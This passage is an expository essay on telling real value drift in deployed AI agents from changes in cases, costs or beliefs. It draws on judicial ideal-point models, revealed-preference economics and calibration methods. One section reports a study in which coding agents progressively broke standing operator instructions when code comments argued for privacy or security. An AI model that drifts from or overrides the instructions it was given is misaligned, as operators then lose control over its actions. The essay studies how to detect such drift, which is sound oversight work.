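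An analyst without an old version of the agent can run the same procedure on two sets of cases handled by the same unchanged agent. For example, the analyst could randomly divide March's customers into two halves, label one half "September", and estimate the drift. If the analyst repeats this with 200 random divisions, about ten of the 95% intervals should exclude zero. If forty do, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because the calculation ignored repeat customers.

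Random halves have nearly the same case mix, so this test can't show whether the adjustment works when traffic changes. Comparing early March with late March can test that, if the agent was the same in both periods. The operator has to confirm that the prompt and tools stayed the same as well as the model, which was the weak point in OpenAI's comparison of weeks within a deployment. If the method finds 3 points of "drift" between two weeks with the same agent, a 6-point change over half a year is weak evidence that the agent changed. Traffic usually changes more in six months than in two weeks, so the short comparison may understate how much false drift the method would find over the longer period.

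Kaplan makes null comparisons part of a larger calibration, modeled on how a laboratory tests a scale. The laboratory weighs the same object twice, weighs an object of known mass, and states the smallest difference the scale can detect. Similarly, Kaplan compares two samples from an unchanged model, measures models with known amounts of induced drift, and reports how large a change the test could have missed when it gives a null result. Kaplan used probes, but the steps also suit logs.

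An unchanged model will not always give the same answers. Kaplan cites a study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When they asked the same version again, its answers differed 2.8% of the time in one case and 7.0% in another. Differences between versions are informative only if they exceed this rate of disagreement within a single version.

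Kaplan also found that most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, not from the AI judge, so asking more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. A log analyst can compare these two sources of noise by grading some replies twice and replaying some requests twice.

### Planting drift of a known size

A method that never raises a false alarm might also miss real changes. To find out, the analyst can plant a change of known size in a copy of the log and see whether the method recovers it.

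For the refund agent, the analyst first draws 1,000 requests from March's log so that 60% have proof, and keeps the agent's decisions. The raw grant rate is about 40% instead of 20%, but the method should report no drift. The analyst then changes one in four of the recorded refusals with proof to refunds, and one in 18 of those without. This raises the grant rate from 60% to 70% for requests with proof and from 10% to 15% for those without, so on March's mix of requests the method should report a drift of 6 points. Repeating this with smaller changes shows how small a drift the method can detect.

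The analyst can use the same log to test how a hidden confounder would affect the result. If the analyst removes proof of hardship from the recorded features and no other feature serves as a proxy for it, the method will attribute the whole 28-point rise to a change in the agent.

These edited logs are easier to analyze than real ones because the planted refunds fall at random within each group. A real update might affect only customers who mention children, or change what the agent asks before it decides. Kaplan found that a single score averaged over all the probes would have missed the drift from harmful fine-tuning, because the change was concentrated in a few dispositions. The analyst should also plant changes that affect only one kind of request.

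To include the customers' reactions, an analyst could have a language model play the customers and let two versions of the agent with a known difference talk to them. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, warn that the simulated users may not stay the same between the two versions. In their example, a language model plays a 30-year-old man talking to two health coaches. The model may start to play a serious athlete with the first coach, who discusses exercise in technical terms, and someone less active with the second, who speaks more generally. If the man is happier with the second coach, this could be because he has become easier to please.

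In their notation, $L$ is the written description of the user, $X$ the user's full set of traits, $A$ the version of the agent and $Y$ the outcome. The simulation produces

$$E[Y \mid A=a, L] = \int E[Y \mid A=a, X, L]\;P(X \mid A=a, L)\,dX.$$

In a randomized experiment with people, the last term would be $P(X \mid L)$, because the agent a person talks to can't change who that person was beforehand. But a language model fills in the missing traits from the whole conversation, including the agent's part. Lin and colleagues found evidence of this in several major open and proprietary model families.

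They detect it with a negative control. After the conversation, they ask the simulated user about a trait that the agent could not have affected, such as race. If $Z$ is the answer, the *total variation distance* between the two versions' users is

$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{Z} \big| P(Z \mid A=1, L) - P(Z \mid A=0, L) \big|.$$

For example, if 40% of the simulated customers who talked to the old refund agent say they have had an account for over a year, and 60% of those who talked to the new one say the same, the distance is 0.20. Chance alone keeps the distance above zero in small samples, so the analyst also needs the distance between two runs with the same agent.

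Adding detail to the written descriptions helps if the details are relevant to the agent and the outcome. Lin and colleagues found that less relevant details had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse. A drift study that scores only the agent's first decision can avoid this bias by generating the opening messages once and giving them to both versions.

### Did the justices move, or did the cases?

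Political scientists who study whether US Supreme Court justices' views drift have only the justices' votes to work from, and the cases change every year. They cannot replay a case to a justice as he was twenty years ago. They have argued for decades about how to tell a change in the justice from a change in the cases.

Epstein, Martin and colleagues (2007), in *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary Justice B, who votes for defendants in nine of ten search cases one year and one of ten the next. Her views may not have changed. She may object to searches without a warrant in both years, and such searches could have been common in the first year's cases and rare in the second's.

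To account for the cases, the study used scores that two of its authors, Martin and Quinn, had developed. The underlying model resembles those used to grade standardized tests, with justices in place of students and cases in place of questions. It places each justice $j$ at a position $\theta_j$, usually read as running from liberal to conservative. The probability that the justice votes for a given side in case $k$ is

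$$\Phi(\alpha_k + \beta_k\,\theta_j),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number $\alpha_k$ reflects how attractive that side is to a justice at position zero, and $\beta_k$ how strongly the case divides the justices along the scale. The scores let each justice's position change gradually from one term to the next.

Epstein and colleagues found that 22 of the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms since 1937 had drifted. Twelve moved left, seven moved right, and three followed more complicated paths.

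Harry Blackmun, the best-known case, told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more liberal than before, and maintained that the Court had moved. But *Justice Harry Blackmun and the Phenomenon of Judicial Preference Change* (Ruger, 2005) describes how he went from usually voting with Warren Burger and William Rehnquist to being much more likely to vote with William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. All five served together for more than a decade, so new justices can't explain the change. Either Blackmun moved relative to the other four, or the Court began to hear different kinds of questions, on which he had always sided with Brennan and Marshall.

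### What votes alone can't establish

Suppose every justice moves to the right by the same amount $c$, and the cases shift to match. The model's prediction stays the same:

$$\alpha_k + \beta_k\,\theta_j = (\alpha_k - \beta_k c) + \beta_k(\theta_j + c).$$

Votes therefore show where the justices stand relative to one another, but not whether the whole Court has moved. To compare different years, the model needs further assumptions. It uses shared colleagues to link justices who never served together, such as Earl Warren and Antonin Scalia, who both served with Brennan. It also assumes that the dividing points of cases come from the same distribution every year. If the votes are consistent with all the justices having moved equally, the model attributes the change to the cases.

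Farnsworth (2007) replied to the drift study with an essay, *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices*. SCOTUSblog's *Academic Round-Up* described drift among justices as obvious but expressed doubt that the scores measured it well.

The assumption about cases can greatly affect estimates of the Court's ideology in the early 1970s. According to *Bridge Ideal Points* (Bailey, 2021), the Martin-Quinn scores suggest that the Court moved sharply to the right and reached a conservative peak around the time it legalized abortion and struck down the death penalty. Bailey's own estimates also show a move to the right, but the Court remains fairly liberal and faces an unusually liberal set of cases. A writer at Good Authority, a political science site, questioned the Martin-Quinn scores because they rated the middle justice of 2005 as more liberal than the middle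 justice of 1973.

Ho and Quinn (2010), in *How Not to Lie with Judicial Votes*, defend the models behind such scores but argue that they work best alongside a close reading of the cases. Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023), in *Measuring Political Preferences*, still consider the scores suitable for studying drift, but acknowledge that justices may vote strategically and that one dimension may not be enough. This is a reasonable defense of findings about relative movement. If the scores of two justices who sit together diverge, a general shift in the cases along the scale can't fully explain it, but the divergence doesn't establish which of the two moved.

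A single scale can also hide which issues a change occurred on. Ho and Morse (2017), in *New Measurement Technologies*, found that Justice Robert Jackson moved to the right after prosecuting at the Nuremberg trials. They suggest this overall pattern may mask a larger shift on economic regulation, though the data are too poor to be sure.

### Linking periods through shared cases

Bailey's solution is to collect positions that different people took on the same case. The Monkey Cage's *The Ideologies of Supreme Court Justices and Presidents* (2010) gives two examples. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 abortion decision, was wrong, and President Obama criticized *Citizens United*, a decision on campaign spending.

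Thomas's opinion of *Roe* helps because it links the two periods. The votes of 1973 largely determine the case's $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and Thomas's position on the scale has to fit those same values. If all the later justices moved by $c$, adjusting the case parameters could no longer offset the move, because changing those for *Roe* would worsen the fit to the votes of 1973.

Bailey's data include 2,380 positions that justices took on earlier cases, alongside 84,115 ordinary votes. They also include 681 positions that presidents took on the Court's cases and more than 42,000 from members of Congress. For another 360 cases, Bailey could tell from their content that one was more conservative than another. Politicians' views also drift, as Bailey's estimates show for several senators. The method therefore allows anyone's views to change, provided that the case means the same thing in both periods.

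That can fail because *Roe* was a new question in 1973, but two decades later it was a precedent people had come to rely on. A justice might think the decision was wrong and still vote to keep it. Criticizing an old ruling also has fewer consequences than casting a deciding vote.

*Collegial Influence and Judicial Voting Change* comes closer to matching by comparing individual justices' votes from one case to the next on recurring questions, such as whether a court may admit evidence from a search. The questions are similar, but the details of each search still differ.

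### When the anchor moves

Bailey had to search for links between periods, such as Thomas's comments on *Roe*. An operator can create thousands of such links by replaying old requests. For example, September's agent can be given a request from March, and it makes the decision again instead of commenting on it.

A replayed request can also be judged under different rules from the original. If September's agent looks up the shop's current return policy to decide a request from March, it may apply rules that weren't in force in March. The replay should therefore supply the policy, search results and date that the original agent had.

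Comparing agents only with each other has the same weakness as comparing justices only with each other. Suppose a company runs three refund agents on the same underlying model, and an update makes all of them 5 points more lenient. An analyst who uses the agents as controls for one another will see no relative change and conclude that the requests became more deserving. A frozen copy that did not receive the update would reveal the change.

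The frozen copy's behavior can change if the provider alters the software that runs it. If the copy becomes 3 points stricter, subtracting its change makes the live agent look 3 points more lenient than it is. To catch this, the operator can replay the same few hundred March requests to the copy every month, with the same stored inputs. The copy's grant rate on these requests should stay the same apart from random variation. If it doesn't, the operator can't use the copy as a baseline until the operator has found the reason.

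## When a change in behavior is evidence of a change in values

Suppose tests on a frozen copy of March's refund agent show that it refuses requests that September's agent grants. The agent's values may have changed, but it could also be more lenient because it believes something new or has become better at part of its job. Economists have a similar problem when shoppers change what they buy, and many of the tools for separating values from other causes come from research on consumers. Researchers have begun to apply these tools to language models, though rarely to study drift.

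### Five explanations for the same leniency

As a simplification, suppose the agent grants a refund when

$$w\,b\,h > c + k f.$$

On the left, $w$ is the weight the agent gives to hardship, $b$ is the probability it assigns to the customer's story being true, and $h$ is how severe the hardship would be. On the right, $c$ is the cost of the refund, $k$ is the agent's estimate of the chance of an audit, and $f$ is the penalty it expects if an auditor objects. For one request in March, let $w = 1$, $b = 0.5$, $h = 40$, $c = 15$, $k = 0.2$ and $f = 50$. The left side is 20 and the right side is 25, so the agent refuses. Any one of these changes would make it grant the same request in September:

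| What changed | From | To | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on hardship ($w$) | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 25 |
| Better ability to verify proof ($b$) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 30 | 25 |
| New belief that audits are rare ($k$) | 0.2 | 0.05 | 20 | 17.5 |
| Cheaper refunds ($c$) | 15 | 5 | 20 | 15 |

A changed instruction is a fifth possibility. It could bypass the comparison altogether, for example by telling the agent to accept every layoff notice.

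Only the first row describes a change in values. Instructions and costs are part of the situation, so matching situations removes their effect if the log records them. Beliefs and abilities are part of the agent, even when a belief comes from its stored memory, so their effect remains even when the situations match perfectly. To separate the explanations, the operator can look at which situations the agent became more lenient in.

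| Explanation | Where leniency should rise | A further check |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on hardship | Refunds and other decisions about struggling customers, such as late fees | It persists when the agent knows the audit rate and the proof is certain |
| New belief about audits | Decisions an auditor might question, with or without hardship | It disappears when the agent knows the audit rate |
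| Better ability to verify proof | Genuine proof that is hard to assess | It disappears when staff have already confirmed the proof |
| Changed instruction | Whatever the instruction covers, from the day it took effect | It disappears when September's agent gets March's prompt |
| Different costs | Every refund that uses the cheaper process | It disappears where the process stayed the same |

The third explanation shows why the grant rate alone is not enough. Suppose 80 of every 100 proofs are genuine and 20 are forged. In March the agent accepts 50 genuine proofs and 10 forged ones. If it accepts 68 genuine and 2 forged in September, it has become better at telling the two apart. If it accepts 58 genuine and 12 forged, it has become more lenient with both. The grant rate rises from 60% to 70% in either case, so the operator needs to find out which proofs were forged, perhaps by contacting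 employers about a sample.

Logged reasoning text can suggest which explanation to check first, but it can't establish which one is correct. It sometimes omits what influenced the model, as with the graders that favored recent dates.

### What choices reveal about preferences

*Revealed preference* means inferring what a chooser prefers from what it chose among the options it had. Paul Samuelson began this line of research in 1938. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts that many economists thought utility was impossible to measure, and that Samuelson wanted to derive the theory of demand from observable choices alone. Hendrik Houthakker completed the derivation in 1950. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to use a finite list of choices to construct a utility function, which gives preferred options higher scores.

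The method applies to a coding agent that has 10 minutes per task to divide between safety checks and new features. In March, a check takes 1 minute and a feature takes 2. By September, because of new tools, a check takes 2 minutes and a feature takes 1.

| | Minutes per check | Minutes per feature | The agent's plan | Time it took | Time the other month's plan would have taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
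| March | 1 | 2 | 2 checks, 4 features | 10 | 8 |
| September | 2 | 1 | 4 checks, 2 features | 10 | 8 |

In March the agent could have carried out September's plan and used the remaining 2 minutes for a third feature. Since it didn't, it must have considered March's plan at least as good as 4 checks and 3 features. If it prefers more of both, it therefore preferred March's plan to September's, which had 4 checks and only 2 features. In September it could have carried out March's plan and added a third check, so by the same reasoning it then preferred September's plan. These choices don't fit any stable preference for more of both. The agent also did more checks after they became more time-consuming, which suggests that it now gives safety a higher priority.

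Now suppose the agent had moved from 4 checks and 3 features in March to 3 checks and 4 features in September. Each plan takes 10 minutes at its own month's task times and 11 at the other month's, so neither would have fit in the time available when the agent chose the other. These choices are consistent with stable preferences. For example, an agent that always does equal numbers of checks and features, then spends any spare minute on whichever is quicker, would do a quarter fewer checks in September without any change in its priorities.

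The general rule uses the costs $p_i$ at which the agent chose plan $x_i$. As *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) defines it, $x_i$ is *directly revealed preferred* to $x_j$ if

$$p_i \cdot x_j \le p_i \cdot x_i,$$

and strictly so if the left side is smaller. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) forbids cycles of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. Afriat's theorem states that choices free of such cycles fit a chooser who maximizes a continuous, increasing utility function, and that other choices don't, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, explain. With only two budgets, the only possible violation is a direct reversal like the agent's. *It's complicated* (2026) uses this fact to test whether people have the same preferences when single as when in a couple.

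Economists also measure how badly choices violate the axiom. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an index, the CCEI, which is calculated by shrinking every budget by the same factor until the contradictions disappear. The coding agent could have carried out the other plan in 8 of its 10 minutes, so the contradiction disappears when the budgets shrink to 80%, which gives an index of 0.8. A value of 0.99 would be a much weaker sign of changed preferences, because the agent could have just wasted a few seconds.

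### One missing cost can reverse the verdict

The conclusion that the agent's preferences were not stable depends on the log recording all the time each feature took. Suppose that in September each feature also required a 2-minute wait for a build server, but the log recorded only working time. Each feature then took 3 minutes, so the agent's plan took 14 minutes and March's plan would have taken 16. If the agent had only 14 minutes, it could not have carried out March's plan, and its choice does not contradict stable preferences. Any unrecorded time of more than 1 minute per feature would have the same effect.

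Overlooking a restriction on the agent's options can also make a change in behavior look like a change in values. If users requested only two features in September, the agent could not have built four. After building two, it had 8 minutes left, enough for exactly four checks, so its priorities could have been the same as in March.

Chance can also produce a reversal, since language models choose partly at random. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that the rule for choosing a model's next token (a word or part of one) is mathematically equivalent to a standard economic model of choice. If $u_i$ is the model's internal score for option $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature, the probability of choosing $i$ is

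$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}.$$

In one experiment, twelve models chose between investments with different returns and risks. The models almost always ranked the investments consistently and rejected options that were worse in every respect. But moving an option to another position in the list could change its score, and adding a clearly inferior third option could change how strongly a model preferred one of the first two.

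These shifts matter most when a model is nearly indifferent between options. At a temperature of 1, an option that scores 0.2 higher than its only rival has a 55% chance of being chosen. If a new position in the list lowers its score by 0.4, its chance falls to 45%, so the model's more frequent choice changes. The chance of an option that leads by 3 would fall only from 95% to 93%. A drift study should therefore match the order and number of options, and give little weight to reversals between plans that the agent rates about equally.

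The models in this experiment answered with a single token and could not reason first. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns more generally that the results of such tests vary with the prompt, model version and subject. It recommends using the tests as diagnostics of a trained system, not as evidence that a model has a stable utility function.

### Constraints before tastes

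Some economists would check for costs they had overlooked before accepting that preferences had changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people is more useful, because an economist who attributes a change in behavior to taste stops looking for changes in prices or incomes that may have caused it.

Stigler and Becker explain some apparent changes in taste as changes in price, with tastes staying the same. They define price broadly enough to include the time and skill it takes to enjoy something. On their account, people who hear a lot of good music often come to listen to more of it because experience makes each hour of listening more rewarding, which lowers the effective price of enjoying music. With heroin, past use reduces the euphoria that a given amount produces, so the effective price of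 euphoria rises. If users' demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to that price, they take more heroin while getting less euphoria.

An agent can gain skill in a similar way. If the refund agent stores notes on how to verify layoff notices, each check takes fewer steps. It may then verify more claims and grant more of them without caring more about hardship.

Stigler and Becker's approach is good advice about where a drift study should look first, because an operator can check tools, prompts and costs more easily than values. But a study that assumed values never change would rule out value drift before it began. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly, and defend it by what it helps to explain.

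The assumption is also less plausible for language models than for people. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model toward several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. If developers can change a model's preferences on purpose, an update could plausibly change them by accident.

### The smallest change in taste that fits

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, take a middle course and calculate the smallest change in taste that would make a series of choices consistent. They assume that only the taste for one good changes, and write the consumer's utility in period $t$ as

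$$u_t(x) = v(x) + \alpha_t x_1,$$

where $v$ is a stable set of preferences, $x_1$ is the amount of that good, and $\alpha_t$ is the shift in taste. They set the shift in the first period to zero. A computer then searches for the series of shifts with the smallest sum of squares that satisfies a version of Afriat's conditions.

A change in taste acts like a change in price. If $\lambda_t$ is the value to the consumer of an extra unit of money, the consumer behaves as though tastes were stable and the price of the good were

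$$\tilde p_t = p_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{\lambda_t}.$$

For the coding agent, time takes the place of money. If it became willing to spend 1.1 more minutes on each check, the effective time per check in September would fall from 2 minutes to 0.9. With that adjustment, the agent's September plan takes 5.6 minutes and its March plan takes 5.8, so the contradiction disappears. If only the agent's taste for checks changed, any shift of more than 1 minute is enough to remove the contradiction.

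This is the same threshold as for the unrecorded cost of a feature, and the choices alone can't tell the two explanations apart. Adams and colleagues prove the stronger result that some series of shifts in the taste for the good will fit any data, as long as the amount of the good differs in every period. They relate this to a 1988 theorem by Hal Varian, which shows that utility theory rules out almost nothing if one price is missing. An analyst can therefore nearly always find a change in values that fits an agent's log. Finding one is evidence of a real change only if the analyst has independent reasons to believe that the recorded costs and options are complete.

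Adams and colleagues applied the method to tobacco in the United Kingdom, using household spending surveys from every second year between 1980 and 2000. They studied people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, grouped by education and by how much they smoked. Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over the period, but the higher price alone could not account for the fall in smoking in any group.

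Among light and moderate smokers, tastes shifted further away from tobacco in people with more education than in people with less. Among heavy smokers, the difference by education was not statistically significant. The survey sampled different households each time, so these results depend on the assumption that changes in taste did not alter people's ranking by how much they smoked.

Rising incomes could have weakened the test. If a budget grows enough, the new choice would have been unaffordable before, so it cannot contradict the old one. Suppose the coding agent had 20 minutes in September instead of 10. Of the combinations of checks and features that would fill those 20 minutes, only ten checks and no features would also have fitted into March's 10 minutes. Adams and colleagues avoided this problem by estimating what each group would have bought with a budget just large enough for its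 previous purchases. An operator can do something similar by comparing tasks with similar time limits.

The tobacco study also shows that this method can count a change in belief as a change in taste. Awareness that smoking causes heart disease rose sharply between 1984 and 1996. A smoker who cared equally about health in both years could have cut down after learning of the risk, and the method would still report a change in taste. Adams and colleagues note that the pattern suggests a link with information but leave the question to later work. Likewise, the method would count the refund agent's new belief about audits as a change in taste unless the analyst had measured the belief separately.

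### Different values or worse reasoning?

Even with a complete record of an agent's beliefs and the tradeoffs it faced, a strange choice could mean either that the agent wants something strange or that it is bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behavior alone can't distinguish the two. They divide an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions. Together they produce the agent's behavior, $p(R) = \pi$. For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behavior from that reward function.

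The refund agent might want to help customers and be good at it. It might want to harm customers and always choose the action that serves this aim worst. Or it might want nothing and follow a fixed rule. In any possible situation, all three agents would make the same decision, so a longer or more varied log would not help to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so describing an agent that tries to harm customers and fails is about as simple as describing one that tries to help them and succeeds. The fixed rule is also simple, because it contains nothing beyond the behavior. A sensible explanation, they argue, is longer because it must also specify which actions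 are mistakes.

One objection is that this last step proves too much. A physicist could also replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens, yet simplicity is still a good guide in physics. An agent's real wants and reasoning might even be the shortest description of how its behavior comes about. This is a fair criticism of the claim that sensible explanations are more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture. But it gives no reason to reject the reversed pair, which is about as simple as the sensible explanation.

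Another reply is that the difference may not matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* observes that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions, and that either can be used to make them. An operator who only wants to forecast next month's refunds can therefore ignore the problem, but one who wants to correct the agent has to know whether its values or its reasoning are bad, because the two need different fixes.

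Armstrong and Mindermann's solution is to add *normative assumptions* about what agents are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge each other's motives. A useful one for a drift study is that an agent's choices reflect its values better when it has the relevant facts. Suppose September's agent grants more refunds, and it may be underestimating what they add up to. If the operator shows it a running total and the extra leniency disappears, a mistake is the better explanation. If the leniency remains, a change in values becomes more likely. The test can't rule out an agent that is trying to harm customers and failing, but no operator has a practical reason to take that explanation seriously.

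### When instructions conflict with values

Values are easier to observe when following them has a downside, such as disobeying an instruction. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) had three models work through 12 coding requests in a row. A standing instruction favored one value over another, such as the usefulness of data over privacy. In some runs, comments in the code argued for the other value. These comments ranged from a colleague's casual suggestion to a notice about an official audit.

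The researchers tested each pair of values in both directions, with and without the comments, and ran each of these four conditions ten times per model. They used fixed rules to identify violations, for example by checking whether the agent had turned anonymization on. If a model abandons usefulness for privacy more readily than it abandons privacy for usefulness, the difference measures how much it favors privacy.

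GPT-5 mini almost never broke the instruction to keep user data identifiable without comments in the test. With comments that argued for privacy, it broke the instruction almost every time by the end. It followed the opposite instruction, to anonymize the data, even under pressure. Claude Haiku 4.5 also moved toward privacy, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from it. In a separate test, where an instruction favored speed over security, GPT-5 mini broke it in every run by the ninth request.

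These results suggest that the models have priorities of their own, but some of the results could have other explanations. Two models increasingly failed to follow an instruction to write passwords into the code, even when there were no comments. A model grader looking for deliberate violations did not confirm that these were deliberate, so the agents may have just failed to apply the instruction. The comments also included factual claims, such as that auditors had flagged the data, and an agent that believed them might have changed its actions without changing its priorities. Different comments argued for each side, so some of the asymmetry could come from one side having better arguments.

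Haiku 4.5's behavior is also harder to explain by a general priority on security. Under pressure, it gave up convenience for security but rarely gave up speed for it. A general priority should affect both decisions, though perhaps not equally if one risk seemed less serious.

Saebo and colleagues tested only three pairs of values, all involving privacy or security, in small codebases with somewhat contrived instructions. The drift occurred within a single session as context accumulated, not between months. But an operator could look for similar conflicts in its logs and compare how often the agent broke instructions in each direction, as in this invented example:

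| Share of instructions the agent broke | Instructions against privacy | Instructions for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| March | 10% | 10% |
| September, with a stronger priority on privacy | 30% | 4% |
| September, with worse instruction-following | 30% | 30% |

The operator would see the same increase in both Septembers if they looked only at instructions that oppose privacy. If they also look at instructions that support privacy, they can tell whether the agent has come to favor privacy or has become less reliable in general.

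### Patterns that favor a value explanation

An explanation based on values is most convincing when a single change in priorities predicts many separate changes in behavior. In the refund formula, raising the weight on hardship from 1 to 1.5 lowers the level of expected hardship ($b \times h$) that earns a refund from 25 to about 16.7. The agent should now grant requests between those levels, while still refusing those below 16.7 and granting those above 25. If it also weighs hardship against costs when deciding whether to waive late fees or extend payment deadlines, the level of hardship it requires for those should fall by a third too. If the agent had only become better at reading layoff notices, decisions that involve no documents would not change in this way.

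The change should also persist when the new behavior takes more effort. An agent that does more safety checks only after they become easier may just be responding to the reduced effort. If it does more checks even though each one now takes more effort, and it has the same time and options as before, its behavior is harder to explain without a change in priorities.

The choices within each period should also be consistent with each other. *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (2016) develops a test for when a chooser's utility function changes and applies it to YouTube data. A drift study could use the same idea. If March's choices and September's choices each satisfy the axiom but violate it when combined, one set of preferences may have replaced another. If September's choices violate the axiom on their own, the agent may have become erratic, or its budget constraints may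 have varied in ways the log did not record. Each period needs enough choices with overlapping budgets, because a handful will often satisfy the axiom even if the agent is erratic.

None of these patterns alone proves that the agent's values changed. An instruction to be kind to struggling customers, or a belief that audits have stopped, could affect how the agent handles refunds, late fees and deadlines all at once. A change in values becomes a strong explanation when the pattern is broad and the operator has also checked the instructions and given the agent the relevant facts.

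### Values as patterns of behavior

Some philosophers and economists would say that having a preference is just making choices in a broad, stable pattern. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define *behaviorism* as the view that preferences and beliefs merely redescribe what people do. They defend *mentalism*, the view that these states are as real as the electrons that physicists infer from experiments. *Interpretationism*, which is related to behaviorism, holds that a system can have beliefs and desires because of patterns in its overall behavior. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that on this view language models could have beliefs and desires without being conscious or intelligent.

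If values are only patterns of choice, much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem disappears. An agent that tries to help customers and succeeds makes the same choices as one that tries to harm them and fails, so the two have the same values. A well-matched log that showed a broad, lasting change in the agent's priorities would then show value drift directly.

One drawback of equating values with patterns of choice is that values can no longer explain behavior. As Beck argues, a choice can't cause itself, so "the agent grants more refunds because it cares more about hardship" would just repeat that it grants more refunds. Beck also objects that choices depend on beliefs. Someone who eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado, has not revealed a preference for wasabi. Thoma (*In defence of revealed preference theory*, 2020) replies that an analyst can include beliefs in the description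 of the options, so that this person chose "what looked like avocado". This keeps preferences behavioral, but the analyst still has to find out what the chooser believed, which for the refund agent includes its beliefs about audits.

The approach is also of little help in predicting choices the agent has not yet faced. Hausman (2024) notes in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, and argues that it depends on what the agent would believe and prefer in that situation. Suppose one refund agent follows the rules because it expects audits and another because it cares about fairness. Their logs could look the same while audits continue, so an operator would need more than the pattern of past choices to predict what each would do without audits.

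Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023) suggests first describing the patterns in an agent's choices and then asking which mental states best explain them. An analyst of the refund agent could first report that it now requires a third less hardship before granting refunds, waiving late fees or extending deadlines. The operator could then tell the agent the audit rate to investigate whether it cares more about hardship or expects fewer audits.
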